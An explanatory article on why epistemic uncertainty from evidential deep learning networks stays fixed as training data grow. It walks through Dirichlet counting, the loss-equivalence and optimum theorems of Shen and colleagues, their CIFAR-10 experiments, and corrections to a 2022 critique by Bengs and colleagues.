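# Why epistemic uncertainty in evidential deep learning does not shrink with more data

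## How evidential networks measure uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods that estimate how far to trust a neural network's predictions. An ordinary classifier maps a photograph to one set of class probabilities, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. An evidential network maps it to a distribution over such sets. Users take a narrow distribution to mean that the 70% is well founded, and a wide one to mean that it is little better than a guess. The first methods appeared in 2018 and spread largely because they take little compute to run.

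Two research groups have argued that the width of this distribution does not measure what its users think it does. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed that a wide class of training objectives pulls the width towards a value that does not depend on the amount of training data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the distribution with a statistical reference and found that the two differ. Both groups built on a 2022 critique by Bengs and colleagues. The dispute is about how the width should change as data accumulate, which can be illustrated by tossing a coin.

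### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a gambler has to predict the next toss of an unfamiliar coin. The toss would be unpredictable even if the gambler knew the coin to be exactly fair. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which no additional information can remove, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats coin flipping as its prototype. The gambler also does not know the coin's bias. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as the coin is tossed more often. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the same example: a person who has flipped the coin a thousand times knows its bias far better than one who has flipped it a handful of times, but the next flip is equally random for both.

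Epistemic uncertainty about a coin's bias should fall with more tosses because every toss comes from the same fixed bias and provides evidence against some of its possible values. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, a bias of 70% heads is still plausible, since a coin with that bias is about 0.4 times as likely to produce this result as a fair coin. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is roughly 10³⁸ times less likely to have produced the result than a fair coin. The estimate keeps improving, but slowly. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error in the estimated bias shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for n tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

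In classification, the true class probabilities at an input x play the role of the coin's bias. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that anyone who knew those probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if several classes had a substantial probability. For example, someone who knew that half of all annotators would label a blurred digit 0 and half would label it 6 would have no epistemic uncertainty about that digit.

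Researchers disagree about exactly what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the field applies these terms to language-model agents, describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, which make opposite predictions. This learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but almost zero if it means the number of models remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is incoherent as the field uses it, but still calls uncertainty "epistemic" if new data resolves it. On any of these definitions, the gambler should have less epistemic uncertainty about the coin after a thousand tosses than after ten.

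### Counting with a Dirichlet distribution

To put numbers on the gambler's knowledge, one needs a distribution over possible biases or, with more than two classes, over possible vectors of class probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. For C classes it has one positive parameter αₖ per class, and its density at a probability vector p = (p₁, p₂, …) is proportional to the product over all classes of

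pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

When every αₖ equals 1, the exponents are zero, so the density is flat and every probability vector is equally plausible. This distribution, Dir(1, …, 1), is the standard prior, and its parameter values of 1 are the prior evidence.

Now let n labels come in, with class k appearing nₖ times. If p were the true vector, the probability of that sequence would be the product of pₖ^nₖ over the classes. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting density, and because both are products of powers of pₖ, the exponents simply add. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters 1 + nₖ. Updating on data therefore amounts to counting: each new label adds one to the parameter of its class. If η stands for the vector of observed frequencies nₖ/n, the update takes Dir(1, …, 1) to Dir(1 + nη), and the sum of the parameters, the total concentration S, becomes

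S = C + n

The average probability of class k under a Dirichlet distribution is αₖ/S, and its variance is (αₖ/S)(1 − αₖ/S)/(S + 1). For given averages, the total concentration S alone therefore determines how wide the distribution is. A coin with 5 heads in 10 tosses leads to Dir(6, 6), and one with 500 heads in 1,000 to Dir(501, 501). Both have an average of one half, but the standard deviation of the heads probability is 0.139 for the first and 0.016 for the second. An ordinary classifier outputs only the averages, so it would give 50/50 for both.

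### Turning the width into a number

Researchers summarise the width in several ways. The simplest is vacuity,

vacuity = C/S

which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced to this field as the "uncertainty mass" of a prediction. After n labels it equals C/(C + n), the share of the total concentration that comes from the prior evidence. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

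Mutual information takes a different route. It starts from the entropy of the average prediction, which counts all uncertainty about the next label, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual probability vectors, which is what would remain if one knew the true vector. The difference is the information that one further label would carry about the class probabilities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces its popularity in machine learning to work by Gal and colleagues in 2017, and its ancestry to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derived the closed form for a Dirichlet distribution:

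mutual information = −Σₖ (αₖ/S) [ln(αₖ/S) − ψ(αₖ + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. With two equally likely classes, both parameters are S/2 and the formula simplifies to ln 2 + ψ(S/2 + 1) − ψ(S + 1), which is about 1/(2S) when S is large.

Malinin and Gales also used the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself:

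differential entropy = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1)(ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S))

Differential entropy is largest for the flat distribution and has no lower limit, so a negative value does not indicate an error. The table gives all of these measures for a coin that lands heads in exactly half of its tosses. The two entropy-based measures are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Tosses n | Total concentration S | Standard deviation of heads probability | Vacuity | Mutual information (nats) | Differential entropy (nats) |
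|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.289 | 1 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.040 | −0.56 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.049 | 0.0196 | 0.0049 | −1.59 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 0.016 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −2.73 |
| 10,000 | 10,002 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | −3.88 |

Once the tosses far outnumber the prior evidence, increasing their number tenfold divides vacuity and mutual information by about ten and lowers the differential entropy by about 1.15. The entropy of the average prediction is ln 2, or 0.693, in every row, so the aleatoric part has to rise as the epistemic part falls. It rises from 0.500 with no tosses to 0.653 after ten, though the coin has not changed. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of the field by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), relays a similar objection that early in learning, a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is itself uncertain, so the subtraction may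 not split the total accurately. The objection is fair for the aleatoric part, but the epistemic part still goes to zero, as it should.

Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. Of the ten classification methods in the overview by Jürgens and colleagues, six use the total concentration, three use mutual information and one uses entropy. The choice can matter a great deal. In one experiment, Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and checked how well each measure separated the digits from Omniglot, a collection of characters from other alphabets. They scored the measures by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. Differential entropy scored 99.8%, while mutual information, computed from the same network, scored 22.3%. Mutual information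 therefore usually gave the unfamiliar characters lower uncertainty than the digits.

### From a count to a network output

The coin is an easy case because every toss shares one bias. Each photograph has its own class probabilities, and a training set typically holds one label for it or none, so counting the labels at an input x is useless. We need something like the number of labels that are informative about x, including those of similar inputs, but we cannot count these directly from the dataset.

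Evidential networks let the network supply this number. Sensoy and colleagues took a standard image classifier and removed its softmax layer, the final step that turns raw outputs into probabilities summing to one. In its place they put a function that only guarantees non-negative outputs, one per class. They called these outputs evidence and set

αₖ = evidence for class k + 1

which has the same form as the coin's 1 + nₖ. In their ten-class illustration, a network produces evidence of 40 for the first class and none for the others. The distribution is then Dir(41, 1, …, 1), with a total concentration of 50, a probability of 0.82 for the first class and a vacuity of 0.2. The arithmetic is that of someone who has seen forty labels, all of the first class. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, take this reading literally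 enough to suggest that "observation" would be a better word than "evidence". Designs vary: some networks, including Malinin and Gales's, exponentiate the raw outputs and add no prior evidence, in which case S can drop below C and vacuity can exceed 1.

Training such a network poses a problem that the coin did not. The training set contains labels and no correct values of S. Worse, doubling every αₖ leaves the average probabilities αₖ/S exactly as they were, so the cross-entropy loss with which engineers train ordinary classifiers cannot tell a narrow distribution from a wide one. Malinin and Gales saw this and concluded that the loss itself had to change. A typical replacement has a data-fit term and a penalty. For an input whose true class is t, it reads

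loss = average of −ln pₜ under Dir(α) + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The data-fit term averages the usual loss over the probability vectors that the distribution covers, and equals ψ(S) − ψ(αₜ). It falls as the average prediction for the correct class rises. It also falls as the distribution narrows, even if the average prediction stays the same. With that prediction held at one half, the term is 1 when S is 2, about 0.74 when S is 12, and approaches 0.69 as S grows. Minimising this term alone would therefore push S towards infinity, even if the labels were fair coin flips.

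The penalty instead discourages narrow distributions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it is zero for a network with no evidence and grows as the distribution narrows. With two classes it equals the differential entropy with its sign reversed, so the penalties follow from the last column of the table. They are 0.56 at a total concentration of 12 and 3.88 at 10,002. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes narrowness. Shen and colleagues give a general objective that covers most of the well-known methods and includes this loss as a special case. The 2018 loss of Sensoy and colleagues differs from this one mainly in using squared error for the data fit.

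### Origins and appeal

Two groups developed the idea in 2018 using different approaches. Malinin and Gales, at the University of Cambridge, trained what they called a prior network to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution on labelled examples and a flat one on other inputs, such as images from another dataset. They set the target sharpness by hand, choosing a total concentration of 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Sensoy and colleagues based their method on subjective logic, a system for reasoning about beliefs in which some belief can be left unassigned to any outcome. Their method needed no outside data. The name "evidential deep learning" comes from their paper.

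The groups also described the width differently. Sensoy and colleagues called it epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales called it distributional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a mismatch between training and test data, and reserved "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Under either definition, the distribution ought to be narrow for an input from the middle of a very large training set, because there is no mismatch. Malinin and Gales's usage therefore gives only limited support to the argument that the width was never meant to shrink as data accumulate.

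In *Posterior Network* (2020), Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann objected that no sample of outside data can represent every input a network might receive, and that a network's raw outputs can take any value far from the training data. Their posterior network compresses the input to a short vector z, then estimates the density of each class's training examples at z. The evidence for class k is that density times the number of training examples in the class. Since a density integrates to one, the total evidence over the space of z equals the size of the training set, and one region can gain evidence only if another loses it. Of the early designs, this one comes closest to real counting, because the evidence grows in proportion to the dataset when the compression and the densities are held fixed. But training adjusts both, using a loss of the kind described above with a penalty weight of 10⁻⁵.

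All these designs attracted people because they require less computation. The established way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to obtain many versions of a model and measure how far their predictions diverge. An ensemble does this by training several networks separately, and Monte Carlo dropout by running one network many times with random parts switched off. An evidential network needs one set of weights and one forward pass, after which the formulas above give the uncertainty without sampling. Ulmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout runs and a single evidential network on a small dataset of iris measurements. At a test point far from all three species, the ensemble and the dropout runs still gave two of them higher probability, while the evidential network gave an almost flat distribution. Sensoy and colleagues similarly rotated a handwritten 1 step by step.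 The ordinary classifier labelled it a 2 and later a 5, with high probability each time, while the evidential network gave high uncertainty after about 50 degrees.

Results like these brought the method into wider use. Jürgens and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 that uses evidential networks to choose which examples people should label next and to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Gao and colleagues see the main demand in high-risk fields such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, where running dozens of networks for every decision may be too slow.

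The iris and rotated-digit demonstrations change the input but keep the training set fixed, whereas the coin table keeps the same coin and adds tosses. For the coin, S equals C + n by Bayes' rule. In an evidential network, S is whatever value lowers the training loss, and Ulmer and colleagues warned that ordinary training does not push Dirichlet networks toward the textbook behaviour. The two demonstrations therefore don't show whether the same network's total concentration at a given input would grow like a count if engineers trained it on ten times the data, and then on a hundred times.

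## The finding that the training objective fixes the uncertainty

Shen and colleagues proved that under many of the standard losses, an evidential network's total concentration should not grow with its training set. The optimal total concentration at any in-distribution input is C + 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight that the engineer picks before training. Adding training data does not change this value.

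In their proof, Shen and colleagues first show that several well-known losses amount to the same objective, and then find its minimum. For classification, both steps need only the Dirichlet density and the definition of KL divergence.

### Several losses with one objective

The designers of evidential networks justified their losses in different ways. Malinin and Gales specified by hand the distribution they wanted for each training example. Joo, Chung and Seo, who introduced Belief Matching in 2020, derived their loss from variational inference, a technique for approximating Bayesian posteriors. Charpentier and colleagues took the posterior network's loss from a general framework for updating beliefs. Shen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that all of these losses train the network to match a target distribution.

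The target is easiest to see in the prior network. Suppose a training example has label t. The designer adds a chosen number ν to the parameter of class t and leaves the other parameters at 1. If eₜ stands for the vector with a 1 in position t and 0 elsewhere, the target is Dir(1 + νeₜ). With three classes, ν = 100 and a label from the first class, this is Dir(101, 1, 1). In the version of the method that Malinin and Gales published in 2019, the loss for a labelled example is

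KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + νeₜ))

A second term pulls the output towards the flat distribution on outside data.

Belief Matching uses the loss from the previous section, which adds λ times the divergence from the flat distribution to the average of −ln pₜ. This loss has no handwritten target, but one appears if we divide everything by λ, which doesn't move the minimum. Let q(p) be the density of the network's Dirichlet distribution, and let ν = 1/λ. The flat distribution has the same density everywhere, so it only contributes a constant:

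loss/λ = average under q of [ln q(p) − ν ln pₜ] + constant

A Dirichlet density raises each pₖ to the power αₖ − 1. Up to a constant factor, then, pₜ^ν is the density of Dir(1 + νeₜ), and ν ln pₜ is its logarithm. The average under q of ln q minus the logarithm of another density is the definition of KL divergence, so

loss/λ = KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + νeₜ)) + constant

This is the prior network's loss without the out-of-distribution data. A penalty weight of 0.01 has the same effect as setting ν to 100 by hand.

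The posterior network's loss replaces the KL penalty with a reward for the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, also weighted by λ. The flat Dirichlet distribution has density (C − 1)! everywhere, so the KL divergence from it equals −ln (C − 1)! minus the entropy. The entropy reward and the KL penalty differ only by a constant, so the two losses are minimized at the same point. The natural posterior network, a 2022 successor that fits one density for the whole dataset instead of one per class, uses the same loss.

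The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also fits the scheme if one reads squared error as the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density, though its target has a different shape. Shen and colleagues conclude that the competing motivations made little difference, and that the methods differ instead in the data-fit term, the prior evidence, the use of outside data and how the network computes α.

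### Where the minimum lies

The derivation so far covers a single label, but the same input can receive different labels, like the blurred digit that annotators split between 0 and 6. Let η(x) be the true class probabilities at input x. Over a very large training set, the average loss at x weights each label's divergence by how often that label occurs:

Σₖ ηₖ(x) KL(q ‖ Dir(1 + νeₖ))

Every divergence in this sum contains the same ln q(p), along with its own −ν ln pₖ. Because the weights add up to one, the sum equals

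average under q of [ln q(p) − ν Σₖ ηₖ(x) ln pₖ] + constant

The part after the minus sign is the logarithm of the product of pₖ^(νηₖ(x)) over all classes. Up to a constant factor, that product is the density of yet another Dirichlet distribution, and the whole expression becomes

KL(q ‖ Dir(1 + νη(x))) + constant

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss at x is therefore lowest when

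α(x) = 1 + νη(x), which gives S = C + ν

This is Theorem 5.1 for classification. With prior evidence α₀ instead of 1, the solution is α₀ + νη(x).

Bayes' rule gave Dir(1 + nη) for the coin, with S = C + n. The two formulas are the same except that ν, the reciprocal of a setting in the loss, has replaced n, the number of tosses. The derivation did not use the size of the training set. The optimal network behaves as if it had seen ν labels at every input, so ν is a number of pseudo-observations. On their conference poster, Shen and colleagues call what these networks learn a "made-up target".

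More data cannot reduce the epistemic uncertainty because the training objective fixes the sum of the predicted parameters. Each label comes with target parameters that sum to C + ν, and training effectively averages these targets. For a fair coin, the average is half of (1 + ν, 1) plus half of (1, 1 + ν). The average also sums to C + ν, however many labels there are.

For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the formula gives S = 2 + 10 = 12. We can check this by computing the loss directly for several symmetric distributions.

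| Total concentration S | Data-fit term | λ × penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.783 | 0.027 | 0.810 |
| 12 | 0.737 | 0.056 | 0.793 |
| 22 | 0.716 | 0.084 | 0.801 |
| 102 | 0.698 | 0.159 | 0.857 |
| 1,002 | 0.694 | 0.273 | 0.967 |

The gain from narrowing the distribution soon runs out, while the penalty keeps rising. The two effects balance at 12.

Under this theorem, an evidential network can still be a good classifier, even though the width of its distribution carries no information about how much data it had. Its average probability for class k at the optimum is (1 + νηₖ)/(C + ν), which is close to the true ηₖ when ν is large.

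### Ten labels and ten thousand labels

The effect of sample size is clearest in a model that does not generalise, such as a lookup table that stores separate Dirichlet parameters for every input. Suppose one input occurs 10 times in the training set and another occurs 10,000 times, and each input's labels are split evenly between the two classes.

Training adds up the loss over all examples. For an input with n labels, the total is

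n × [average data-fit term + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, 1))]

because every example brings its own copy of the penalty. The factor n multiplies both terms. It makes the loss curve steeper but leaves its lowest point in the same place. With λ = 0.1, both inputs end up with Dir(6, 6), a total concentration of 12 and a mutual information of 0.040 nats. The next table compares this with the counting posterior, and adds inputs with 2 and 100 labels.

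| Labels at the input | S after training | Mutual information after training | S from counting | Mutual information from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.040 | 4 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.040 | 12 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.040 | 102 | 0.0049 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.040 | 10,002 | 0.00005 |

If the loss instead included the penalty once per input, with a weight of 1, the data-fit part would grow with n but the penalty would not. The minimum would then be Dir(1 + nη), the counting posterior.

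The two methods agree at 10 labels only because a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to 10 pseudo-observations. At this weight, training overstates the uncertainty of inputs with more than 10 labels and understates it for inputs with fewer. The understatement is the bigger practical worry at small penalty weights. With λ = 0.0001, an input that occurs once in the training set would get Dir(10,001, 1), the distribution a gambler would reach after 10,000 heads in a row. Discussions of this result tend to focus on the overstatement because the complaint is that uncertainty fails to vanish.

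### Conditions and exceptions

For Theorem 5.1, Shen and colleagues assume that training reaches the global minimum of the loss, that the network can output any α at any input, and that the loss averages over the true distribution of inputs and labels, which requires unlimited data. The lookup table shows that the last assumption is not essential, because the same algebra holds for a finite training set if the observed label frequencies replace the true ones.

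The uncertainty can also stay nearly fixed when a network doesn't have unlimited flexibility. Consider a network that has learned to distinguish vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 but can't yet distinguish the four kinds of vehicle, so it has to give all vehicles the same output. The best shared output is again 1 + νη, where η is now the label frequencies among vehicles, and its total concentration is again C + ν. When the network learns to recognise every vehicle perfectly, its accuracy on vehicles rises from 25% to 100%. With λ = 0.01, its mutual information for a vehicle falls only from about 0.037 to about 0.035.

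The loss also favours total evidence of ν at each training input in the posterior network. The network can reach this value even though its evidence over the whole space of compressed inputs must add up to the number of training examples, N. It can do so by spreading the compressed inputs out, because evidence of ν over a region of volume N/ν adds up to N. If N doubles, the network can double the volume and keep the evidence at each point the same. The experiments below partly answer whether training finds this solution.

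The theorem applies only to inputs from the training distribution. The loss does not constrain the output for other inputs unless the designer adds a term for data from outside it, as in the prior network, where the target for such data is the flat distribution. A network could therefore have the same total concentration for all familiar images and a much lower one for unfamiliar images.

All of the formulas above use the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the network's own distribution. The original 2018 prior network used the forward divergence, which averages over the target. For a fair coin, its target is a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated near a heads probability of 1 and the other near 0. A single Dirichlet distribution can't have two separate peaks in the interior, so Shen and colleagues expect it to spread out over the whole range, possibly reducing accuracy.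 With ν = 10, the best fit is roughly Dir(0.42, 0.42), which is less concentrated than the flat distribution. The forward divergence therefore has a different optimum, but that optimum doesn't depend on the sample size either.

For the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the target is not a Dirichlet distribution. With flat prior evidence, its density at p is proportional to

exp(−‖p − η(x)‖²/λ)

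This is a bell curve around the true class probabilities, cut off where probabilities would become negative. Its width depends on λ and, again, not on n. The network can only output the closest Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters have no simple formula. The exact result S = C + ν therefore does not hold for the loss that gave evidential deep learning its name, but the uncertainty is still independent of sample size.

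Shen and colleagues name two methods that their theorem does not cover. The first is a loss that Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023, which uses the Fisher information of the Dirichlet distribution, a measure of how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in its parameters. In that loss, the assumed noise in the labels depends on the network's own output, so a term that is constant in the proof changes during training and the equivalence no longer holds. Shen and colleagues still expect, without proof, that the network will fit an arbitrary target because it uses a single model, but they concede that this target could be a better one. The second method is deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predicting continuous quantities. For this method, Shen and colleagues rely on Meinert and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the optimum of the loss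 is a degenerate distribution and attributed the method's good results to the optimisation process. A general version of the theorem does cover other regression methods, including the regression form of the natural posterior network.

Newer designs may need their own analysis. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) reports a variant whose epistemic uncertainty decreases with more data.

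The theorem also sharpens a 2022 critique by Bengs and colleagues, who required that the expected uncertainty fall as the training set grows and that the distribution shrink to a single point in the limit. They argued that the posterior network's loss violates the first requirement if λ is zero or too small, and the second if λ is too large. Shen and colleagues found that two of the three proofs wrongly took the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0 instead of −∞. After the correction, they say, the claim about small positive values of λ no longer holds. Under Theorem 5.1, if λ is zero, the optimum is a point mass from the start, so there is no uncertainty left to reduce. If λ has any positive value, the optimum is Dir(1 + νη(x)), which never shrinks to a point.

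### The experiment on growing training sets

To see whether real networks behave this way, Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of evidential network on CIFAR-10 samples of different sizes. They used Belief Matching, the reverse-divergence prior network, the posterior network and the natural posterior network. They then measured each network's accuracy and average mutual information on a held-out test set, averaging the results over five runs.

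Accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed "almost constant" in all four cases. If the evidence at each image had grown in proportion to the training set, mutual information would have fallen about tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 images. The plots by Shen and colleagues show mutual information on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.01 and 0.1, so a tenfold drop would span the full distance between the marks and be hard to miss, though a change of 10% or 20% would barely show.

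Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial data, using points in a plane drawn from three Gaussian clusters. They trained a small three-layer network on sets of about 100 to 1,000 points. Accuracy was already above about 95%, and mutual information again did not vanish as the training set grew. The first version of their paper, *Improved Evidential Deep Learning via a Mixture of Dirichlet Distributions* (2024), had shown the same pattern for Belief Matching and the posterior network.

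In a further plot on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues included a network that learns from many separately trained models. Its mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, so the flat curves do not seem to come from an insensitive measurement.

The vehicle example suggests why accuracy rose while mutual information barely changed. More images let a network draw finer distinctions, so its average predictions improve. But the total concentration that minimises the loss is the same for a coarse group of images as for a fine one. Users who rely on mutual information to judge whether the network needs more data would see about the same value before and after the accuracy doubled.

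The theorem predicts a specific level of mutual information as well as a flat line, so how well the experiment supports it depends on both. Shen and colleagues give 0.0001 as their default penalty weight. With ten classes, this puts the optimal total concentration at 10,010 and the optimal mutual information between 0.00038 and 0.00045, depending on how the true class probabilities are spread. The axis in their plot suggests that the measured values were higher, probably by a factor of ten or more. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the predicted mutual information would be 0.035 to 0.040, which fits the axis much better, so they may have used a larger weight for this experiment.

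Incomplete training is another possible explanation. Shen and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 data and ended training early if results on a validation set stopped improving. Networks that stop early may not be near the global minimum. A minority of test images with very low total concentration could also raise the average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mutual information stays roughly flat over a tenfold range of training data, for four methods on one image dataset, but weaker evidence that the networks settle at the value Theorem 5.1 predicts.

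A constant value can also be very small. At the default penalty weight, an optimal ten-class network has a vacuity of about 0.001 for every familiar image. The vacuity would be just as low if the network had trained on a tenth of the data and made far more mistakes, so checking only that the reported epistemic uncertainty is close to zero for familiar inputs would not reveal that it is constant.

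### The effect on aleatoric uncertainty

The true aleatoric uncertainty depends only on the class probabilities at the input. By the same formula, an optimal evidential network estimates it as the average entropy under Dir(1 + νη(x)), which also depends on ν and hence on the penalty weight.

In a ten-class problem, an image that every annotator would label the same way has a true aleatoric uncertainty of zero. The table shows the values the optimal network would give for such an image, with the last two columns in nats.

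| Penalty weight λ | Total concentration S | Probability of the correct class | Mutual information | Reported aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.550 | 0.190 | 1.487 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.918 | 0.035 | 0.428 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.991 | 0.0038 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The prior evidence causes the distortion. Each of the nine wrong classes keeps a parameter of 1, and with only ten pseudo-observations for the correct class, those nine units make up almost half of the total. At λ = 0.1, the reported aleatoric uncertainty for an unambiguous image would therefore be more than half of 2.303, the maximum entropy for ten classes. For a fair coin, the reported value at the same λ is too low, at 0.653 instead of 0.693.

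Shen and colleagues also tested this by training the same four methods with different penalty weights on CIFAR-10 and on the three clusters. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with the weight in their plots, which cover weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The clusters are more informative because we know their true aleatoric uncertainty. The nearest two cluster centres are about 3.6 units apart and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classes hardly overlap and the true value is close to zero. For a point that certainly belongs to one cluster, the theorem predicts reported values of about 0.015, 0.10 and 0.47 at weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The vertical axis in Shen and colleagues' plot runs from 0 to a little over 0.4, which is consistent with those predictions.

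This second result is less damaging than the one about epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian who counts labels also gets a distorted aleatoric estimate at first, as in the example of ten coin tosses, but the distortion fades as labels accumulate. In an evidential network it persists however much data there is, but the engineer can make it negligible by choosing a small penalty weight, because the distribution then concentrates around the true class probabilities. At the default weight of 0.0001, the unambiguous image has a reported value of 0.009, which few users would notice.

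## Comparing the reported uncertainty with the variation between training samples

A fixed width is an error only if the network ought to report some other width. For a coin, Bayes' rule gives that width. For an image classifier, engineers usually cannot compute the exact Bayesian answer, so critics of evidential networks have looked for other standards. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set out how an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should behave as the training set grows. Two years later, the same three researchers, with Mira Jürgens and Nis Meinert, proposed comparing the reported uncertainty with the distribution of predictions that an ordinary network would give for an input if it were trained many times, each time on a newly drawn training set.

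Suppose 100 gamblers each toss the same fair coin 10 times and record the share of heads. Their answers will scatter around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.158. If they each toss it 1,000 times, the standard deviation falls to about 0.016. This spread measures how far a single gambler's answer typically lies from the truth. On this view, the epistemic uncertainty that a network reports should match how much its predictions would vary between training samples.

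### Two requirements for a loss

A network can learn class probabilities from labels because losses such as cross-entropy are proper, meaning that they are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Bengs and colleagues point out that a network can't learn a Dirichlet distribution over those probabilities in the same way. A coin has one fixed bias, so we never observe biases drawn from Dir(α), and there is no true Dirichlet distribution for the prediction to match. In a 2023 follow-up, they argued that virtually no loss for such distributions can be proper in the way cross-entropy is.

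Their two requirements instead concern the distribution that minimises the loss over N tosses of one coin. Monotonicity requires that the distribution's expected uncertainty never rise when N grows by one, and that it fall at least once. Convergence requires that the distribution approach a point mass at the coin's true bias as N grows. They call a loss "appropriate" if it meets both requirements.

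The monotonicity requirement applies to the average over all possible runs of tosses, because a single surprising toss can rightly make a gambler less certain. After ten heads in a row, the counting posterior is Dir(11, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.077. If the eleventh toss is tails, it becomes Dir(11, 2), and the standard deviation rises to 0.096. On average over runs, though, the variance falls with every toss, and the counting posterior meets both requirements.

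Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper deals with losses that have no penalty. The data-fit term averages the loss over the network's distribution of possible coin biases. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both convex, so predicting with the average bias never gives a higher loss than averaging the loss over the distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses. A point mass at a heads probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.611 nats per toss on those tosses, whereas the counting posterior, Dir(8, 4), has an average loss of 0.655. A point mass would still have the lower loss after 10,000 tosses. Even after a single toss that lands heads, the best distribution is a point mass on a coin that always lands heads. Uncertainty is zero from the start and can't fall with more data, so the loss violates monotonicity.

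Theorems 2 and 3 cover losses with a penalty, which works like a reward for entropy. If λ is above a certain bound (Theorem 2), convergence fails because some wider distribution has a lower expected loss than the point mass at the true bias. If λ is below another bound (Theorem 3), the point mass minimises the loss at every sample size and monotonicity fails as before. Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that there might be values of λ between the two bounds to which neither theorem applies.

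### The dispute over the proofs

The proofs of Theorems 2 and 3 both compare a wider distribution with a point mass. They use 0 as the entropy of the point mass, an error that Shen and colleagues found. The correct value is −∞, which gives a point mass an infinite loss for any positive λ.

The correction strengthens Theorem 2. The proof required some wider distribution to have a lower loss than the point mass. Since the point mass has infinite loss, every distribution of finite entropy has a lower loss. Convergence therefore fails for every positive λ, as Theorem 5.1 also implies.

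Theorem 3 fails, because a point mass can no longer minimise the loss. Switching to the entropy of discrete distributions, for which a point mass does have entropy 0, doesn't fix this. A distribution that gives equal weight to two coins with heads probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501 has entropy ln 2, but its squared error is only 0.00000025 higher than if all the weight were on their average. Theorem 3 requires λ to be no larger than the ratio of the extra loss to the entropy for every distribution. This ratio approaches zero as the two probabilities get closer, so no positive λ meets the condition.

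Monotonicity still fails for positive λ, but for a different reason than in the 2022 paper. With logarithmic loss, the best distribution after N tosses is Dir(1 + νη̂), where ν is 1/λ and η̂ is the observed frequencies. At λ = 0.1, one toss of a fair coin gives Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.077. A very long run gives Dir(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.139. Expected uncertainty rises with more tosses because short runs tend to be lopsided, and at a fixed total concentration a lopsided distribution is narrower than a balanced one. If h is the observed share of heads and p the true probability, the variance increases with h(1 − h), whose average over runs is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N). This average grows with N for any coin that can land both ways, whatever the positive value of λ.

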